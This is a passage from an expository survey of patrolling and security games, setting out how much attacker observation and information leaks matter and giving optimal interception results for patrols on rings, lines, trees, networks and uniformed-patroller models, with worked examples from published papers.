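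Watching for longer does not always help the attacker. Suppose a guard protects one of two targets each day, and the targets are worth 1 and 0.99. If the attacker has watched for one day, the guard can limit the expected damage to about 0.497 at best, almost the same as if he knew how likely she was to protect each target. If he has watched for two days, he attacks the more valuable target unless he saw her there both times. She can exploit this by protecting that target about 61% of the time, which reduces the expected damage by about 0.03, to about 0.47. But if he actually knows her probabilities, he attacks the other target and the expected damage is 0.60, about 0.11 more than she could have guaranteed.

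An and colleagues found much larger gains in simulated games with five targets and payoffs between −100 and 100. Against an attacker with ten observations, a defender who planned for full knowledge did 26 points worse than one who planned for exactly ten. However, these attackers learned very slowly, because their initial belief carried as much weight as 55 observations. After seeing a guard at the same target ten days in a row, such an attacker would still think the chance of finding her there was only about one in three. The defender also knew the attacker's initial belief, which no real defender could count on.

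In the same simulations, overestimating the number of observations the attacker had made reduced the defender's score less than underestimating it. The defender lost 21 points by planning for ten observations when the attacker had made one, and 41 points by planning for one when the attacker had made ten.

Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, argue that in a zero-sum game the defender can often ignore the limits on his watching. If she plans for full knowledge, a less informed attacker cannot do more damage than she calculated. Compared with a plan made for exactly *k* observations, she gives up at most an amount of the order of

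√( ln(*mdk*) / *k* ),

where *m* is the number of guards and *d* is the number of targets that each can cover at once.

This bound shrinks slowly as observations accumulate. With one guard who covers one target, and payoffs between −1 and 1, the constants in the proof allow a loss of up to 0.88 after 20 observations and 0.17 after 1,000. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the theorem guarantees little against an attacker who has watched an airport for 20 days. The bound does not hold when the game is not zero-sum, and Blum and colleagues give an example in which the loss is close to 1/2 even after many observations. The simulations of An and colleagues were not zero-sum, so their results do not contradict the theorem.

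*A Patrolling Game for Adversaries with Limited Observation Time*, by Asghar and Smith, applies the idea to a patroller who moves around a graph. An intruder watches her for a limited time and estimates how likely she is to make each move. He then attacks, or leaves if his estimate is too uncertain. The patroller can therefore protect the site by making attacks likely to fail, or by making her move probabilities so hard to estimate that he leaves.

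Asghar and Smith compared a patrol designed with both aims in mind with one designed only for the worst case. In a simulation with seven locations, they obtained these results, where a lower gain for the attacker is better for the patroller:

| | Hard to learn | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who gave up | 67% | 1% |
| Average gain after limited watching | 1.96 | 3.88 |
| Expected gain with perfect knowledge | 6.79 | 4.25 |

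The patrol that is hard to learn halves the gain of attackers with little time, but it is much worse if the plan leaks.

In a second simulation, with ten locations, attackers gained an average of 25 against the hard-to-learn patrol and 29 against the worst-case patrol. The hard-to-learn patrol did better only because it deterred some attackers. Asghar and Smith sorted 100 simulated attackers into nine groups by how cautious they were and how long they had watched. In three groups, everyone gave up when facing the hard-to-learn patrol. In five of the other six, attackers gained more against it than against the worst-case patrol. These figures are rough, with only about 11 attackers per group, but they suggest that a hard-to-learn patrol is a poor choice against a bold attacker.

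An attacker may not need much time to learn when and where to strike. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* simulates one who starts without knowing how the robots choose their routes. He has between five minutes and an hour, and while he watches he trains a small neural network to predict where an attack would succeed. He can do this without attempting an attack. If an attack takes 90 seconds, he notes where the robots are, waits 90 seconds and checks which locations they have not visited. Once at least half of his time has passed, he can decide to strike at the next opportunity the network predicts. He outperformed earlier attacker models in tests on three maps with teams of up to 12 robots.

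### When part of today's plan leaks

An attacker who knows the random plan may also learn one fact about today, such as whether a particular entrance has a checkpoint. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) shows that one such fact can be enough to ruin a good plan.

In their example, two guards protect two of four targets each day. The defender's payoffs are as follows.

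| Attacked target | Guarded | Unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 or 4 | 2 | −1 |

Without a leak, the defender's best plan is to guard targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each. Her expected payoff is then 0 whichever target the attacker chooses.

Now suppose the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard. The defender can achieve those probabilities by guarding targets 1 and 2 together on two thirds of days, and 3 and 4 together on the rest. If the attacker sees a guard at target 1, he knows that 3 and 4 are unguarded and attacks one of them, so she loses 1. If he sees no guard there, he attacks target 1 and she loses 2. Her expected payoff falls to −4/3.

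The defender can raise her expected payoff to −8/9 by using all six possible pairs of targets while guarding each target with the same probability as before. Her best plan is to guard target 1 every day and place the other guard at target 2 with probability 5/9 and at targets 3 and 4 with probability 2/9 each. The attacker then learns nothing by looking at target 1, and the defender's expected payoff is −1/3.

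Xu and colleagues prove that a key step in the usual method of computing the best plan is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly on all large cases. The step is manageable if only a few targets can leak. In tests with payoffs from Los Angeles airport, planning for a leak removed about a third of the loss it would otherwise have caused. When any target might leak, the defender could do almost as well in simulated games by guarding each target with the usual probability and choosing the combinations of guarded targets as randomly as possible.

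Attacks in this model are instantaneous, so the guards have no time to react. When attacks take longer, a mobile patroller is less vulnerable to a leak of her current position, because she may still reach the target before the attack is complete.

### Whether to assume the worst

Bošanský and colleagues assume full observation because attackers may have watched for a long time or have reliable intelligence. The assumption also gives the defender a guarantee that does not depend on guessing correctly what the attacker knows. If the fence robots stop 43% of fully informed observers, they stop at least 43% of attackers who know less. The guarantee does not cover a thief who has next week's rota. It can also fail when the two sides value the targets differently, because a poorly informed attacker may then attack a target that matters more to the defender than to him.

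On the 12-segment fence, planning for a fully informed observer when the intruder actually chooses at random lowers the detection probability from 0.917 to 0.575. The opposite mistake, planning for a random choice when the intruder is fully informed, lowers it from 0.43 to 0. These losses are of similar size, so a planner who was sure that most intruders were uninformed might reasonably tell the robots never to turn.

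But intruders can choose whether to watch the patrol before attacking, and the way the robots move affects that choice. If the robots never turn, an intruder who waits to see one go by raises his chance of success from 8% to 100%, so almost any intruder would find it worthwhile. If they turn at random, even full observation raises his chance only from about 43% to 57%. The share of informed intruders is likely to rise once the robots stop turning, so the 44% threshold is safe to use only if something prevents intruders from watching.

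Sometimes the attacker gains little by watching. *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* (2019) considers a defender who sends a fixed number of patrollers past a location during a set period. The attacker can benefit from counting them as they pass, but not by much if the period is far longer than the time he has to watch and attack.

Full observation is a sensible assumption for boats and for robots patrolling an open fence, where a few minutes of watching may reveal a weakness. It is much less plausible for a plain-clothes guard inside a closed building, where planning for it could needlessly sacrifice a good deal of protection.

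## Patrolling when the attacker cannot see the patroller

In the game that Alpern and colleagues introduced in 2011, the attacker may know the patroller's random plan but never sees her. The site has *n* nodes, all worth the same, and every attack takes *m* periods. The score is the probability that the patroller intercepts the attack, and *V* is the value of the game.

The game has two forms. In the one-off game, the patroller works a single shift of *T* periods. She can start and finish anywhere, and the attack must fit inside the shift. In the periodic game, she repeats a round of *T* periods forever, so her last node must be the same as her first or adjacent to it. An attack can start in one round and finish in the next. For example, if each round runs from midnight to midnight, a five-hour attack can start at 10 pm and finish at 3 am. For the same *T*, the patroller never does better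 in the periodic game than in the one-off game, because she has fewer walks to choose from and the attacker has more starting times.

### Between 1/*n* and *m*/*n*

The patroller can always stop at least one attack in *n* by picking a node at random and staying there. The attacker, for his part, can settle on *m* periods and attack a random node during them. She can visit at most *m* different nodes in that time, so her chance of visiting his is at most *m*/*n*. Therefore

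1/*n* ≤ *V* ≤ *m*/*n*.

If an attack takes one period, the two bounds are equal and the layout of the site makes no difference.

For longer attacks, the patroller can reach *m*/*n* in the one-off game on any graph with a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a closed route that visits every node exactly once. She picks a random starting node and then follows the route without stopping. (If *m* is *n* or more, she stops every attack.)

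Suppose five rooms form a ring and an attack takes two periods. The guard picks her first room at random and walks clockwise, one room per period. If the attacker strikes room 3 in periods 7 and 8, two of the five possible starting rooms stop him, because one brings her to room 3 in period 7 and another brings her there in period 8. The same is true of every other room and time, so she stops 2/5 of attacks. She can't do better if the attacker chooses a room at random and strikes in periods 7 and 8, because she can visit at most two of the five rooms in that time, so the value of the game is 2/5.

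The guard needs to make only one random choice, at the start of her shift. For the same reason, a steady circuit is best against a random intruder at a fence. But anyone who saw the guard once could predict the rest of her shift.

Alpern and colleagues suggest designing a facility so that it has a Hamiltonian cycle. The patroller can then intercept an attack with probability *m*/*n*, the maximum for any graph, so extra doors do not help.

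In the periodic game, the tour fits only if *T* is a multiple of *n*. With four rooms in a ring and two-period attacks, the value is 1/2 for *T* = 4 but 9/20 for *T* = 5, because the patroller has to spend an extra period in some room each round. Alpern and colleagues write that making the round one period longer than the ring always lowers the value, but the five-room ring is an exception. With *T* = 6, the patroller can pick one of the five pairs of neighboring rooms at random and alternate between them. Each room belongs to two pairs, so she still stops 2/5 of attacks, as with *T* = 5.

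### Tools for other graphs

Many sites have no Hamiltonian cycle. Suppose a gallery has five rooms. Room 1 has doors to rooms 2, 3 and 4. Rooms 2 and 3 also have doors to room 4, and room 5 connects only to room 4. An attack takes three periods, and the guard repeats a three-period round.

Symmetry reduces the number of plans to consider. Rooms 2 and 3 have the same neighbors, so the attacker loses nothing by attacking them with equal probability.

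Dominance rules out choices that are never better than some other choice. The guard has no reason to stay in a room for three periods in a row, because she could spend the middle period next door and still stop every attack on the first room that lasts two or more periods. So if she visits room 5 during a three-period attack, she must also visit room 4 during that attack. Any patrol that stops an attack on room 5 would therefore also stop one on room 4 at the same time, so the attacker has no reason to attack room 4.

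Decomposition means dividing the site into parts and patrolling only one of them, chosen at random. If the guard can guarantee *V*ₖ when she patrols only part *k*, she should choose that part with probability proportional to 1/*V*ₖ. She then stops any attack with probability at least

1 / (1/*V*₁ + 1/*V*₂ + …).

In the gallery, she can stop every attack on rooms 4 and 5 by moving between them. Among rooms 1, 2 and 3, she can guarantee only a 1/2 chance of stopping an attack, because a three-period round is too short to include both 2 and 3. Decomposition therefore guarantees her a chance of at least 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3 across the whole gallery.

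The guard cannot do better, because the attacker can choose his target from an independent set, which is a set of nodes such that no patrol can stop attacks on two of them during the same periods. Rooms 2, 3 and 5 are independent, since going from one to another and back takes four periods. If he attacks one of the three at random, the guard stops him with probability at most 1/3, so the value of the game is 1/3.

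The guard can also reach 1/3 with a covering set, which is a set of patrols that together visit every node, where each patrol stops every attack on the nodes it visits. Here she needs three patrols, between rooms 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 4 and 5. In general, if the largest independent set has *I* nodes and the smallest covering set has *J* patrols, then 1/*J* ≤ *V* ≤ 1/*I*.

Having to return makes a large difference in this gallery. In a one-off shift of three periods, the guard could walk 2–1–3 with probability 2/5, and 1–4–5, 2–4–5 or 3–4–5 with probability 1/5 each. She would visit each room with probability 3/5, which is the upper bound *m*/*n*.

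A tighter bound than *m*/*n* applies to bipartite graphs, whose nodes form two groups such that every edge joins a node in one group to a node in the other. Let *b* be the size of the larger group, with *m* at most 2*b*. The attacker picks a random node in this group. The patroller can reach a new node there only every second period, so she visits about *m*/2 of the *b* nodes during the attack, and

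*V* ≤ *m*/(2*b*).

If *m* is odd, the patroller might visit (*m* + 1)/2 nodes rather than *m*/2, so the attacker also chooses at random between two starting times one period apart. In the one-off game, the bound is exact if every node in one group has an edge to every node in the other.

A lobby with four separate wings is a graph of this kind, with *b* = 4. If an attack takes two periods, the guard can stop only 1/4 of attacks. Three doors joining the wings in a row would create a Hamiltonian cycle through the lobby and raise that share to 2/5.

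*Optimizing Periodic Patrols against Short Attacks on the Line and Other Networks* (Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki, 2018) solves the periodic game with two-period attacks on every graph when *T* is even. Each edge gets a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weights of the edges at every node add up to at least 1 and the total weight of all edges is as small as possible. The value of the game is 1 divided by this total. The patroller picks an edge with probability proportional to its weight and goes back and forth along it. In one five-node example, the three sides of a triangle have weight 1/2 each, and an edge between the other two nodes has weight 1. The total is 5/2, so the value is 2/5. The smallest set of edges that touches every node has three edges, so choosing equally among them would guarantee only 1/3.

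### Six rooms in a row

Alpern and colleagues (2011) study a row of six rooms with *T* = 5 and *m* = 3. The value of the game depends on its form and on whether the attacker can freely choose when to attack.

| Version | Interception probability |
|---|---|
| Periodic | 4/11 ≈ 0.364 |
| One-off | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| One-off, with every starting time equally likely | 13/30 ≈ 0.433 |

By dominance, the attacker can ignore rooms 2 and 5, which are next to the ends. In the periodic game, the guard repeats 1–2–3–2–1 with probability 5/11, repeats its mirror image 6–5–4–5–6 with probability 5/11, and goes back and forth between rooms 3 and 4 with probability 1/11. In each case she starts at a random point in the round.

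The round 1–2–3–2–1 stops attacks on room 1 at four of the five possible starting times, and attacks on room 3 at three of the five. The guard therefore stops an attack on room 1 with probability 5/11 × 4/5 = 4/11, and an attack on room 3 with probability 5/11 × 3/5 + 1/11 = 4/11. The attacker can prevent the guard from doing better than 4/11 by attacking at a random time, choosing each end room with probability 7/22 and each of the two middle rooms with probability 2/11.

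In the one-off game, the attack must start in period 1, 2 or 3, so it always includes period 3. A guard who is in room 1 in period 3 therefore stops every attack there. She chooses one walk at random, taking 3–2–1–2–3 or its mirror image with probability 1/4 each, and 2–1–2–3–4, 2–3–4–5–6 or their mirror images with probability 1/8 each. This stops any attack with probability at least 3/8.

The attacker can limit the guard's chance of stopping him to 3/8 by choosing with equal probability among eight attacks. Six are on the two end rooms, at each of the three starting times. The other two are on rooms 3 and 4 in periods 2 to 4. No walk stops more than three of the eight. He doesn't attack the middle rooms earlier or later than this because a guard who walks 3–2–1–2–3 would catch him in room 3 in the first or last period of her shift. If he had to make every starting time equally likely, he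 could not avoid those periods, and the guard could stop 13/30 of his attacks.

### Guarding a border

Papadaki, Alpern and colleagues (2016), in *Patrolling a Border*, solved the one-off game on a line of any length, for shifts of at least 2*m* periods. The obvious patrol, walking back and forth between the ends from a random starting point, protects the ends poorly because the patroller passes each middle node twice per round trip but each end only once. With ten nodes and attacks lasting three periods, she stops 1/3 of attacks in the middle and only 1/6 at the ends. Alpern noticed the same problem at his daughter's swimming lesson, where the teacher went up and down a row of seven children, giving each a short swim in turn. His daughter, at the end of the row, got half as much attention as her neighbor.

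The solution is to spend some shifts at the ends. With probability (*n* − 1)/(*n* + *m* − 1), the patroller walks the whole line. Otherwise she picks either end with equal probability and walks back and forth over a stretch short enough that she stops every attack there. On the six-node line with *m* = 3, she walks the whole line with probability 5/8 and guards the last two nodes at each end with probability 3/16. She stops an attack on an end node with probability 5/8 × 3/10 + 3/16 = 3/8, and an attack on node 3 or 4 with probability 5/8 × 6/10 = 3/8.

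This patrol is optimal on most longer lines, but short lines and two-period attacks have different solutions.

| Line of *n* nodes | Value |
|---|---|
| *n* up to (*m* + 2)/2 | 1 |
| *n* from (*m* + 2)/2 to *m* + 1 | *m*/(2(*n* − 1)) |
| *n* = *m* + 2, with *m* even | 1/2 |
| *m* = 2, any *n* from 3 up | 2/*n* if *n* is even, 2/(*n* + 1) if *n* is odd |
| All other cases | *m*/(*n* + *m* − 1) |

The attacker's best plan is more complicated than the patroller's. If *n* − 1 is a multiple of *m*, he can attack at a fixed time, at a node chosen at random from 1, 1 + *m*, 1 + 2*m* and so on. For other long lines, Papadaki and colleagues needed four more attack patterns, some of which vary the time as well as the place.

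A patroller who must repeat a short round may do worse. Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki suggest that a sniffer dog's attention span or the time between refueling stops might determine the length of a round. On a seven-node line with two-period attacks, the value is 1/4 for a round of any even length, but 5/21 for a round of three periods. A round of five periods is long enough to restore the value to 1/4.

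### Attacks anywhere along a road or pipeline

An attacker can damage a pipeline at any point, not just at a few nodes. *Continuous Patrolling Games* (Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki, 2020) studies a network of total length μ, patrolled at speed 1 against attacks that last α time units. The attacker can keep the probability of interception to at most α/μ by attacking a random point at a fixed time, because the patroller covers at most a length α during the attack.

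If a closed route covers every stretch of the network exactly once, the patroller can stop an attack with probability α/μ by starting at a random point on the route and following it without stopping. On a straight line, the value is only α/(μ + α). For a fence of length μ = 1 and attacks of duration α = 1/2, she can stop half of the attacks if the fence forms a closed loop, but only a third if it is straight.

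Other networks require a more general tour. Suppose a closed route of length *L* visits every point *k* times, with the visits at least α apart. Each visit stops any attack that began at that point within the previous α time units, so a patroller who starts at a random point on the route stops any given attack with probability at least *k*α/*L*.

If attacks are short, the patroller can use a route that covers every stretch twice and turns back only at dead ends, where she waits for α time units. With *l* dead ends, this takes 2μ + *l*α time units, so she stops attacks with probability

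2α/(2μ + *l*α) = α/(μ + *l*α/2).

This is the best possible result if α is no longer than the shortest loop or twice the shortest dead-end road. For a branching network of length 9 with five dead ends, the value is 1/7 when α = 2. An editor quoted in a revised version of the paper by Alpern, Bui and colleagues (2020) says short attacks are a reasonable assumption because a real attacker wants to leave the site as quickly as he can.

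On a tree, which is a network without loops, longer attacks require extra tours near the dead ends. A point belongs to the extremity set *E* if cutting the tree there would leave a piece shorter than α/2. The patroller tours the whole tree and adds a second tour of each part of *E*. If λ(*E*) is the total length of *E*, this takes 2(μ + λ(*E*)) time units and passes every point at two times at least α apart, so she stops attacks with probability at least

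α/(μ + λ(*E*)).

In 2020, Alpern and his co-authors conjectured that this patrol is optimal on every tree. Bui and Lidbetter proved the conjecture in *Optimal Patrolling Strategies for Trees and Complete Networks* (2022) by constructing attack plans that hold the patroller arbitrarily close to this probability.

Suppose three roads, each 2 units long, meet at a junction, and an attack lasts 2 time units. The extremity set is the outer half of each road, so λ(*E*) = 3 and the value is 2/(6 + 3) = 2/9. A plain tour of the tree takes 12 time units and reaches each dead end once, so it stops only 1/6 of attacks at the dead ends. In Bui and Lidbetter's construction, the attacker strikes each dead end with probability 2/9 and a random point on the inner halves of the roads with probability 1/3. He starts at a random time in a very long interval.

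Bui and Lidbetter also study complete networks, in which a road joins every pair of nodes. A complete network with four nodes has six roads, here each of length 1. They form three pairs, and the two roads in each pair share no node. If the patroller leaves out one pair, the other four roads form a closed route of length 4. She leaves out a random pair and starts at a random point on the remaining route. Any given point on a road is on her route with probability 2/3, so she stops an attack there with probability 2/3 × α/4 = α/6 if α is at most 4. This equals the upper bound α/μ. For longer attacks the value is lower than α/6.

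### Random attack durations and imperfect detection

Lin and colleagues extended the 2011 game to random attack durations in 2013 and to imperfect detection in 2014. On a ring of *n* rooms with the same random duration *D* everywhere, a randomly started tour is still optimal. It stops an attack with probability

E[min(*D*, *n*)]/*n*,

and the attacker can hold the patroller to this by striking a random room at a fixed time. With five rooms and attacks that take one or three periods with equal probability, the value is 2/5, the same as for attacks that always take two. If attacks take one or nine periods with equal probability, the guard stops only 3/5 of them (all of the long ones and a fifth of the short ones), although she would stop every attack that took the average of five periods.

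If the guard on a ring of *n* rooms notices an attack with probability β on each visit, and attacks take *m* ≤ *n* periods, the value of the one-off game is β*m*/*n*. For the five-room ring with two-period attacks, lowering β from 1 to 0.8 reduces the value from 0.4 to 0.32.

A steady tour may be a poor choice if the rooms differ. Suppose an attack takes one period in one of the five rooms and four periods in each of the others. The tour stops only 1/5 of attacks on the first room but 4/5 of attacks on the others. If the guard instead spends 3/8 of her shifts sitting in the first room and tours on the rest, she stops half of the attacks on every room. Lin and colleagues use approximate methods to find patrols for more complicated sites, and Alpern and colleagues note that these methods can handle large problems.

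### Minimizing the time to discovery

In Mellor and colleagues' model, the patroller minimizes the expected time to discovery at the worst-protected location. The attacker may know her schedule but not where she is in it. He can therefore choose the location with the longest average time to discovery, but he cannot time his arrival to exploit a gap between her visits.

If travel takes no time, the patroller divides her effort among the locations in inverse proportion to their detection rates. With two locations whose rates are 1 and 2, she spends 2/3 of her effort at the first and 1/3 at the second, and the expected time to detect an attack at either is 1.5. Mellor and colleagues prove that varying the effort at a location over time, while keeping the same average, can only increase the expected detection time there.

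When travel takes time, one option is a simple cycle, which searches each location once per round. The best order is the one with the shortest total travel time. If a round takes *c* time units, including a search of length *x* at a given location, the patroller is away from that location for *y* = *c* − *x*. The expected time to discovery there is

1/λ + (*y*/*c*) × (1/λ − *y*/2 + *y*/(1 − e^(−λ*x*))).

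The term 1 − e^(−λ*x*) is the probability that one full search finds an attacker who is already there. Very short searches often miss him and waste time on travel, while very long ones leave the other locations unguarded.

With two locations one time unit apart and detection rates of 1, the best search lasts 2.71 time units, and the expected time to discovery is about 3.3, compared with 2 if travel took no time. If the locations are three time units apart, the best search lasts 3.73 time units, but the share of her time that the patroller spends searching each location falls from 36.5% to 27.7% because she spends more time travelling.

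If the detection rates differ, the patroller adjusts the search times until the expected time to discovery is the same at every location. Suppose three locations are each one time unit apart and have detection rates of 1, 1 and 2. In the best simple cycle, she searches each of the first two for 2.30 time units and the third for 1.28, which gives an expected time to discovery of 4.72.

On a line of three or more locations, the patroller does better with a sweep cycle, which searches the middle locations in both directions, than with a simple cycle, which passes them on the way back without searching. If the patroller takes the best simple cycle and splits each search equally between the outward and return journeys, the middle locations get two searches per round instead of one, which lowers their expected time to discovery. Nothing changes at the ends, because the two halves of each search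 there run together. The patroller can then search the middle locations slightly less, which shortens the round and lowers the expected time to discovery at the ends too.

For three locations spaced one time unit apart with detection rates of 1, sweeping reduces the expected time from 5.93 to 5.66. The patroller searches the middle location for 1.12 time units on each pass and each end for 2.83 time units per visit.

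A sweep is not always best on a line. If one location is 10 time units from a pair that are only 0.1 apart, the best sweep takes 14.08 time units on average to find an attacker. The patroller can reduce this to 14.01 by searching each location in the pair twice before going back. The same idea helps much more in a ring of four locations made up of two distant pairs. The best simple cycle there averages 21.37 time units, but searching both locations in a pair twice before crossing to the other pair reduces this to 16.53. Mellor and colleagues do not have a general method for finding the best pattern.

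## Patrolling when the attacker sees the patroller only at his own target

In the 1970s, New York City put a uniformed policeman on every subway train. In the first months, he walked from one end of the ten-car train to the other and back again. If he spent one period in each car, a mugger in an end car could wait for him to leave and then have 17 periods before the policeman returned. Steve Alpern later modeled this problem as a game, first with Stamatios Katsikas and then also with Paul Chleboun. In *The Uniformed Patroller Game*, the attacker waits at his chosen target and sees the patroller only when she is there. The uniform stands for anything that makes her recognizable at close range, such as a marked car. The patroller's score is again the probability that she intercepts the attack.

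The patroller has a base, from which she can reach any of *n* locations in one period. To get from one location to another, she has to pass through the base. The attacker picks a location, waits for her to visit it, and counts the periods after she leaves. If she comes back, he starts counting again. He begins his attack in the *d*-th period of her absence, and the attack takes *m* periods, counting that one. If *m* were 1, he would always win, so *m* is at least 2.

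The patroller uses a location-only patrol that treats all locations alike. From the base, she goes to each location with probability *p* and stays put with probability 1 − *np*. From a location, she always goes straight back to the base. Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas prove that lingering cannot help her, because if she cuts out the extra periods she spends at other locations, she reaches the attacked one at the same time or sooner. The attacker has no reason to attack the base, because the patroller is never away from it for two periods in a row.

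### Two-period attacks

When a two-period attack begins, the attacker can see that the patroller is not there. She can stop him only by arriving in the next period, so she has to be at the base when he begins. The interception probability is therefore

(probability that she is at the base when the attack begins) × *p*.

The attacker cannot change *p*, so he looks for the moment when she is least likely to be at the base. In the first period after leaving him, she is certain to be there. She then returns to him with probability *p*, goes to another location with probability (*n* − 1)*p*, or stays at the base with probability 1 − *np*. If she does not return, the probability that she is at the base in the second period is

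(1 − *np*) / (1 − *p*).

More generally, suppose she is at the base with probability *c* in one period and does not come to him in the next. The probability that she is at the base in that next period is then (1 − *npc*)/(1 − *pc*). This falls as *c* rises, because if she is at another location now, she will be back at the base in the next period. It is therefore lowest in the second period of her absence, since she is certain to be at the base in the first. The attacker should strike in the second period whatever *p* is, so he does not need to know her plan.

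Against this attack, the patroller's interception probability is

*p*(1 − *np*) / (1 − *p*).

If she never stays at the base, *p* is 1/*n* and the result is 0, because in the second period of her absence she is sure to be in some other wing. By sometimes staying, she keeps open the possibility that she is still one move away from him. Staying too often leaves her with too few visits. The best compromise solves *np*² − 2*np* + 1 = 0, which gives *p* = 1 − √((*n* − 1)/*n*), and the value of the game is

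*V* = (2*n* − 1) − 2√(*n*(*n* − 1)).

With ten locations, she goes to each one with probability 0.051 and stays at the base with probability 0.49. She stops about 2.6% of attacks, while an unseen patroller stops 1/*n*, or 10%, so being visible reduces her success rate by nearly a factor of four. As *n* grows, the probability of staying approaches 1/2 and *p*, the probability of going to any given location, approaches 1/(2*n*). The attacker then finds her at the base about half the time, and she stops close to 1/(4*n*) of attacks.

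The table shows how the attacker's delay affects the result if she uses the best patrol for ten locations.

| Attack begins in | Probability that she is at the base | Interception probability |
|---|---|---|
| First period of absence | 1 | 0.051 |
| Second period | 0.51 | 0.026 |
| Third period | 0.76 | 0.039 |
| Fourth period | 0.64 | 0.033 |
| After a very long wait | 0.68 | 0.035 |

Other models give the attacker the same limited view but make different assumptions about how long he waits to attack. Yang and colleagues assume that an attacker with "local visibility" strikes right after the patroller leaves. Planning for that would be a mistake here, because the best patrol against an immediate two-period attack never stays at the base. It stops a tenth of those attacks, but an attacker who waited one more period would always succeed. *A Formal Framework for Mobile Robot Patrolling in Arbitrary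 Environments with Adversaries* (2009) lets an intruder enter any number of turns after he last saw the robot. The number of possible delays is then infinite in principle, and computing the patrol can take much longer.

### Longer attacks

If *m* is odd, the patroller should never stay at the base. In a five-period attack, four periods remain after the one in which the attacker has seen that she is absent. Whether she begins at the base or in another wing, she makes exactly two visits in those four periods, each to a random location. With ten locations, she misses him both times with probability 0.9², so she stops 0.19 of attacks. For any odd *m*, the value is

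*V* = 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^((*m* − 1)/2),

and every delay is equally good for the attacker.

An unseen patroller can stop 0.25 of five-period attacks by touring the ten locations in a fixed order from a random starting point. The loss is therefore much smaller than for two-period attacks, and not all of it comes from being seen. An unseen patroller who chose each location at random would stop only 0.23, because she would sometimes waste a visit on a location she had just checked.

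| Attack duration | Seen at the target | Unseen, random choices | Unseen, fixed tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.145 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.190 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.190 | 0.231 | 0.250 |

When *m* is odd, a visible patroller loses a fraction that approaches 1/*m* as the number of locations grows, compared with the same random patrol unseen. The attacker makes sure she is absent in one of his *m* periods, and one period matters less in a longer attack.

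Attacks that last an even number of periods suit the attacker better, as the small step from 0.100 to 0.109 shows. A patroller who never stayed at the base would gain nothing from the fourth period, since the attacker could time his attack so that she was at the base then. By staying there about 20% of the time, she gains a little. Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas prove that a delay of two periods is optimal for every attack duration and every number of locations. The published version, *Adversarial Patrolling in a Uniform* (Alpern, Chleboun, Katsikas and Lin, 2022), describes the factor of four as a loss that occurs "in some cases."

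### What the patroller could gain from a memory

All these values for a visible patroller assume that she chooses her next move from her current location alone. This is a common assumption for robots, but a human guard at the base would know whether she had just arrived. In the 2018 version of *The Uniformed Patroller Game*, Alpern and Katsikas let her use this knowledge in a game with three locations and two-period attacks. She then stays at the base with probability 0.35 if she has just come back and 0.09 if she was already there. Her probability of intercepting the attack rises by about a third, from 0.101 to 0.136.

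A longer memory might help more, but only up to a limit. Suppose that in every period of her absence from a location she returned with probability at least *h*. Her absences would then last at most 1/*h* periods on average. But she can visit only one location every two periods, so her absences from at least one of the *n* locations must average 2*n* − 1 periods or more. Against an attacker who knows her plan and picks the best delay, she can therefore stop at most 1/(2*n* − 1) of two-period attacks, however much she remembers. With ten locations this limit is 1/19, or 0.053, so being visible must reduce the 0.1 she could achieve unseen by nearly half. The rest of the fourfold loss may come from her lack of memory.

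Alpern and Katsikas also require the patroller to respect the symmetry of the site, which can make the patrol even less effective. On a ring of four nodes, she must go clockwise and counterclockwise with equal probability. She then stops only 3/4 of five-period attacks, although she could stop them all by always walking clockwise, since she would return to every node in time.

### Sites where the attacker should wait longer

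On a line of nodes, the end nodes are the most exposed, and the attacker may have to wait much longer than two periods. Alpern and Katsikas solved small cases numerically, trying every delay up to 15 periods.

| Site | Attack duration | Best delay | Interception probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of four nodes | 2 | 4 | 0.103 |
| Line of four nodes | 4 | 4 | 0.296 |
| Line of five nodes | 2 | 10 | 0.065 |
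| Line of five nodes | 4 | 8 | 0.189 |

A patroller who has just left an end node is still next to it and needs several periods to wander toward the far end. In a lobby with separate wings, she can be in another wing after two periods, and all the other wings are equally far away.

The exact delay hardly matters on these lines if the attacker waits long enough. On the five-node line, an attacker who needs two periods is intercepted with probability 0.0646 if he waits ten periods and 0.0664 if he waits for a very long time. The patroller can therefore expect to gain little when an attacker does not know the best delay.

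If every node is one move from every other, the delay makes no difference. The patroller moves to a random other node each period, so her chance of returning is always 1/(*n* − 1). With ten nodes she stops 1/9 of two-period attacks, compared with 1/5 if the attacker cannot see her. Memory would not help her here, because she can visit only one node per period, so the argument about average absences gives a limit of 1/(*n* − 1), which she already reaches.

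Alpern and Katsikas also tested whether the attacker gains by seeing which way the patroller leaves, using a ring of four nodes around a center and two-period attacks. Once she adjusts her patrol, his extra information lowers the interception probability only from 0.1695 to 0.1667. Seeing her everywhere would help him far more in the lobby with separate wings, because he could start a two-period attack whenever she was in another wing and always succeed. *Stochastic Strategies for Robotic Surveillance as Stackelberg Games* (Duan, Paccagnan and Bullo, 2020) studies an intruder who can always see a robot's position.

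### Visible patrollers who lose nothing

Lin reached a very different conclusion about uniforms in *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter*. A defender sends patrollers around a perimeter, choosing their starting times, directions and speeds, subject to a limit on how many she sends per hour in the long run. Each patroller who passes an attack in progress detects it with the same probability. Lin proved that the defender can achieve the same detection probability with uniformed patrollers as with undercover ones if she carefully randomizes the gaps between them.

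For example, suppose an attack takes ten minutes, the defender can send one patroller every 40 minutes on average, and a patroller who passes an attack always notices it. If patrollers leave exactly 40 minutes apart, undercover ones stop a quarter of attacks, but uniformed ones stop none because the attacker begins as soon as one has gone by. Now suppose that every ten minutes the defender independently sends a patroller with probability 1/4, always in the same direction and at the same speed. Every attack then includes one moment when a patroller might pass, and the chance that one does is 1/4, whatever the attacker has seen. Undercover patrollers cannot do better, because the average number of patrollers passing in ten minutes is only 1/4.

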